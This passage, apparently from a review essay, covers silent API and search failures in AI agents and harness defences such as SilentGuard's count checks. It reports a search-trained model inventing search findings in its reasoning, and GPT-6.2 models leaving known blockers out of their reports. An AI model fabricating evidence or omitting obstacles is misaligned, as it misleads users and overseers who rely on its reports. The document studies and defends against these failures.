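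Here false negatives were more than three times as common as invented figures, as one would expect from the history of closed-world systems. But Li and colleagues chose services whose accepted values were not fully published, so 41% is not the rate for ordinary tool use. The type of question also matters. The tasks required counts, and a model can easily report an empty list as zero.

### Listing the accepted values

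Adding the accepted department names to the schema removed the failure. Models chose an unrecognised name in 88 of 88 attempts with the original schema and in 0 of 89 with the new one. The list shows the model which names to use, and if the model still uses another, the software can reject the request and return the accepted values. Models used a value outside the list in 3 of 395 calls.

For two other conditions, the API's publisher had already listed the accepted values in prose, and the models failed silently in only 9 of 178 attempts. They could therefore use an unfamiliar vocabulary once they had seen it. They needed no list for languages, because they used standard codes such as `en` and `fr`, which they had presumably learned in training.

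An incomplete list of accepted values causes a different error. One car-search API describes its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepts `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models set the filter to "used" in all 23 attempts. The search then returned 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind. The three-query comparison cannot detect this error, because "used" is a valid value and the API applied it correctly. Detecting it requires comparing the query with the user's request. Listing every accepted value in the schema removed this error as well.

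Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, whose platform they used to reach the commercial APIs. They point out that the results are unflattering to the vendors behind the platform. The results are more favourable to Monid itself, because its software produced 110 of the 111 open errors. The survey of public API descriptions does not depend on Monid, but the tests on live services do.

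### A search tool that admits failure

Document searches usually have the opposite problem. A standard search tool returns its best few passages even if none is relevant, so the reply doesn't show that the search failed.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when a search tool reports that it found nothing reliable. They used 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They ran each question with the full index and with a reduced index that had every passage containing the answer removed. With the reduced index, the tool could return the message "No reliable results were found for this query", followed by a warning that the index might not contain the information.

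The table shows the results when the answer was not in the index. The rows add up to less than 100% because some runs ended without an answer.

| Models | Search tool | Abstained | Wrong | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ordinary | 24% | 65% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Admits failure | 84% | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 | Ordinary | 1% | 46% | 37% |
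| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 | Admits failure | 3% | 43% | 39% |

For the first three models, the message turned most wrong answers into abstentions. With the ordinary tool, models had often copied a wrong answer from an irrelevant passage, and the message left them no passage to copy from. Haiku was less consistent than the average suggests, since with the message it abstained on 80% of one set of questions but only 34% of the other.

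Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly reacted. They answered from their training and were right almost as often as they were wrong. This may be better than not answering if the user wants the best available answer, but even a right answer is a failure if the user needs it to be supported by a particular collection of documents.

These results limit the comparison with expert systems, because MYCIN's code fixed what happened when a fact was missing, while the response of language models varies from model to model. The three that abstained behaved much like a program with an open-world policy, which treats a missing fact as unknown, while Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 could also draw on what they had learned in training. The models in this test rarely treated a failed search as a "no", partly because the questions asked for particular facts instead of counts.

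A sixth model, Search-R1, is a small model trained to search and rewarded only for matching the right answer. It abstained less than 1% of the time with either tool. When the tool reported failure, the model searched more and then usually answered wrongly. In 72% of those wrong runs, its written reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that giving credit only for right answers encourages guessing.

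The wording and position of the message also mattered. When it suggested trying another query or answering "unknown", the first three models' average abstention rate rose further, to 92.5%. When the tool instead returned its usual passages with a low-confidence warning, the rate was only 29%. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, an instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) worked better than the tool's message, raising their abstention rate to 17%.

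In these tests, the tool failed openly on every question whose answer the researchers had removed. A real search tool has no list of those questions. Chandradevan and colleagues also tried a simple detector that used search scores to estimate whether a search had succeeded. With it, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose only from about 14% to 26%. A language model that judged the passages detected many more failures, 61% and 71% on the two sets of questions, but it also blocked the search on 28% and 36% of the questions that had an answer. This is the same trade-off as with a threshold for answering.

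### Checking a count with two more queries

Software can often detect failures involving counts by arithmetic. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes SilentGuard, a system that uses this idea. SilentGuard runs in the harness, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls and returns the results to the model.

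Suppose a catalogue contains 120 human tissue samples, of which 30 are from the liver. An agent asks how many samples are both human and from the liver. The harness sends this query, then two more of its own. One asks for human samples that are not from the liver, and the other for all human samples. The first two counts must add up to the third:

N(human and liver) + N(human and not liver) = N(human).

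| Query | Working service | Service that ignores the tissue condition |
|---|---|---|
| Human and liver | 30 | 120 |
| Human and not liver | 90 | 120 |
| Sum of these two | 120 | 240 |
| Human | 120 | 120 |

The working service passes because 30 + 90 = 120. The faulty one returns 120 for every query, so its sum is 240 instead of 120. SilentGuard repeats the check for each condition in the query, since a service may ignore any of them. The harness can detect the fault without having the right answer.

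Such faults are common in real services. Dip and colleagues sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, and 11 responded to at least one mistake with a wrong or incomplete result that looked normal. Ten ignored a filter whose name was slightly wrong and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large. Six of the 14 APIs whose page limits could be tested returned fewer records per page than requested and gave no error. Three ignored a filter with a mistyped value, such as a bad date.

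### Warning the model or withholding the number

Dip and colleagues then tested whether agents use such a check. They gave seven open-weight models counting tasks on a catalogue of 400 records and added faults to the service. Each fault repeated on every call, so retrying did not help. The table compares four ways of handling a result that failed the check.

| What the harness did | Wrong answers with faults | Lowest and highest model | Right answers without faults |
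|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the model | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warned the model and permitted "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the number | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The warning alone changed little. In a test with an earlier version of the check, the models usually still gave the number after a warning, but their stated confidence fell to 0.43, from 1.00 on fault-free tasks, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

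Permission to abstain helped substantially only when the model also had evidence of a fault. When the prompt allowed abstention but there was no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong. With both permission and evidence, one model was still wrong 59% of the time. Withholding the number worked on every model because the harness accepted only a count that had passed the check. After two rejected attempts, the harness returned an answer saying that the count could not be determined.

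Three newer models from OpenAI showed the same pattern, except that GPT-5.6 Sol, unlike most other models, responded to a warning. Without any guard, Sol gave wrong counts in 89% of the runs with faults, more than the average open model. A warning reduced this to 11%. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna were still wrong 54% and 63% of the time after a warning. When the harness withheld the number, all three were wrong at most 1.4% of the time.

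The warning also lowered these models' average share of right answers on tasks without faults, from 92% to 72%. With SilentGuard, the share was 98%.

### The cost in unanswered tasks

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by not answering. In the runs with faults, the seven open models gave no count 96% of the time with it, compared with 10% without a guard. Their share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%.

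Most tool calls in practice probably do not fail, so Dip and colleagues also estimated results for a mix of tasks with and without faults. If a quarter of the tasks have a fault, their figures imply roughly the following results per 100 tasks.

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| SilentGuard | 65 | 2 | 33 |

In this mixture, SilentGuard removes about 20 wrong answers and loses about three right ones. It loses so few because it tests the result itself instead of relying on the model's confidence. But it also leaves 33 questions openly unanswered instead of 10.

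The 1.7% applies only to faults that the check can detect. If the catalogue treats "liver" as matching any tissue whose name begins with that word, including "liver tumour", it might report 45 matching samples and 75 others. These add up to 120, so the wrong count passes. Dip and colleagues wrote six new types of fault after finishing the method and ran the harness on them without a model. The harness reduced wrong answers only from 61% to 24.5%, and right answers fell from 39% to 19%.

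The check can also reject a correct answer. If five of the 120 human samples have no tissue recorded, a service may leave them out of both the liver and the non-liver counts, as SQL does with nulls. The counts are then 30 and 85, which add up to only 115, so the harness withholds the 30 even though the service applied the condition correctly.

Dip and colleagues tried to recover more answers by having the harness recount by another method when a check failed. On the six new types of fault, this raised the number of right counts from 41 to 79, but it also raised the number of wrong ones from 53 to 102. In 49 cases the harness marked a wrong count as verified, which is worse for the user than an abstention because it looks the same as a correct count.

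A more successful way to recover answers, similar to Li and colleagues' schema fix, is to compare the request with the API's published list of parameters and reject unknown names before the query runs. In a test of SilentGuard on nine real public APIs, the agents received documentation with one filter name changed. Without a guard, 90% of the answers were wrong and 3.5% were right. With SilentGuard, 21% were wrong and 69.5% were right. Nearly all of the improvement came from the parameter check. After a rejection, the agent could correct the name, whereas a failed count check shows only that the number is unreliable.

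That remedy works only when the mistake is in a parameter's name. When the researchers gave the agents the wrong date format for one service, the parameter's name was valid, so checking it did not help. A different test caught most of these errors by changing the date in the query and checking whether the count changed. It reduced wrong answers from 97% to 20%, mostly because the agents abstained.

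### Missing fields in scientific tools

A count check cannot find information that an API never returns. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such gaps in ToolUniverse, a collection of software that connects AI agents to scientific databases. A fact in one of these databases can be left out by the database's API or by the wrapper, a small program that translates between the API and the agent.

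AMPSphere is a database of peptides that may kill microbes. Its website shows the estimated probability that each peptide is active against microbes and the probability that it destroys red blood cells, but its API returns neither. An agent asked to find a safe peptide would therefore lack two of the facts it most needs. Similarly, the BiGG database's API returned a null for the organism that one metabolic model described, although search results on the website named the organism. An agent could easily take that null to mean that the organism was unknown.

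The researchers used a language model to read each tool's documentation and propose possible failures, then tested for them with an agent. Two of the researchers checked the results for 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. They traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper. The most common problem was missing data or fields, with 38 instances.

Relatively few failures began with the agent, but it often passed on failures from elsewhere to the user. When the agent used a single tool, it generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention possible silent ones, such as a wrapper that cut off a list of results. If an API returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent calls them "the records", it falsely implies that the list is complete.

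The 91 failures cannot be used to estimate how common such gaps are, because the researchers tested places where the documentation suggested a problem. The paper also gives two different accounts of how they chose the 15 databases. The agent used a light version of Gemini, so a stronger model might have detected or reported more of the gaps.

### Obstacles that models leave out of their reports

Better APIs would not prevent every silent omission, because a model can receive a clear error and still leave it out of its report. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did in two tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

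Suppose a user asks an agent to add up twelve monthly sales files, and the March file is missing. The file system returns an error, but the agent adds up the other eleven files and reports the result as the year's total. Because the tool returned an error, a rule for detecting silent failures would not flag it. The omission happened when the model wrote its report without mentioning the missing file, which made the reported total for the year false.

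*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, relays OpenAI's summary that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. However, the new models did worse at reporting known obstacles. Greater capability did not bring more complete reporting in these two tests, though the tests cannot show how often the problem occurs in ordinary work.

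OpenAI also found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. As a further safeguard, a harness could attach a list of failed tool calls to the agent's report, since it already has a record of them. Physicians had to question MYCIN to see which rules had failed, but the user in the sales example would see that the March file was missing without having to suspect it.
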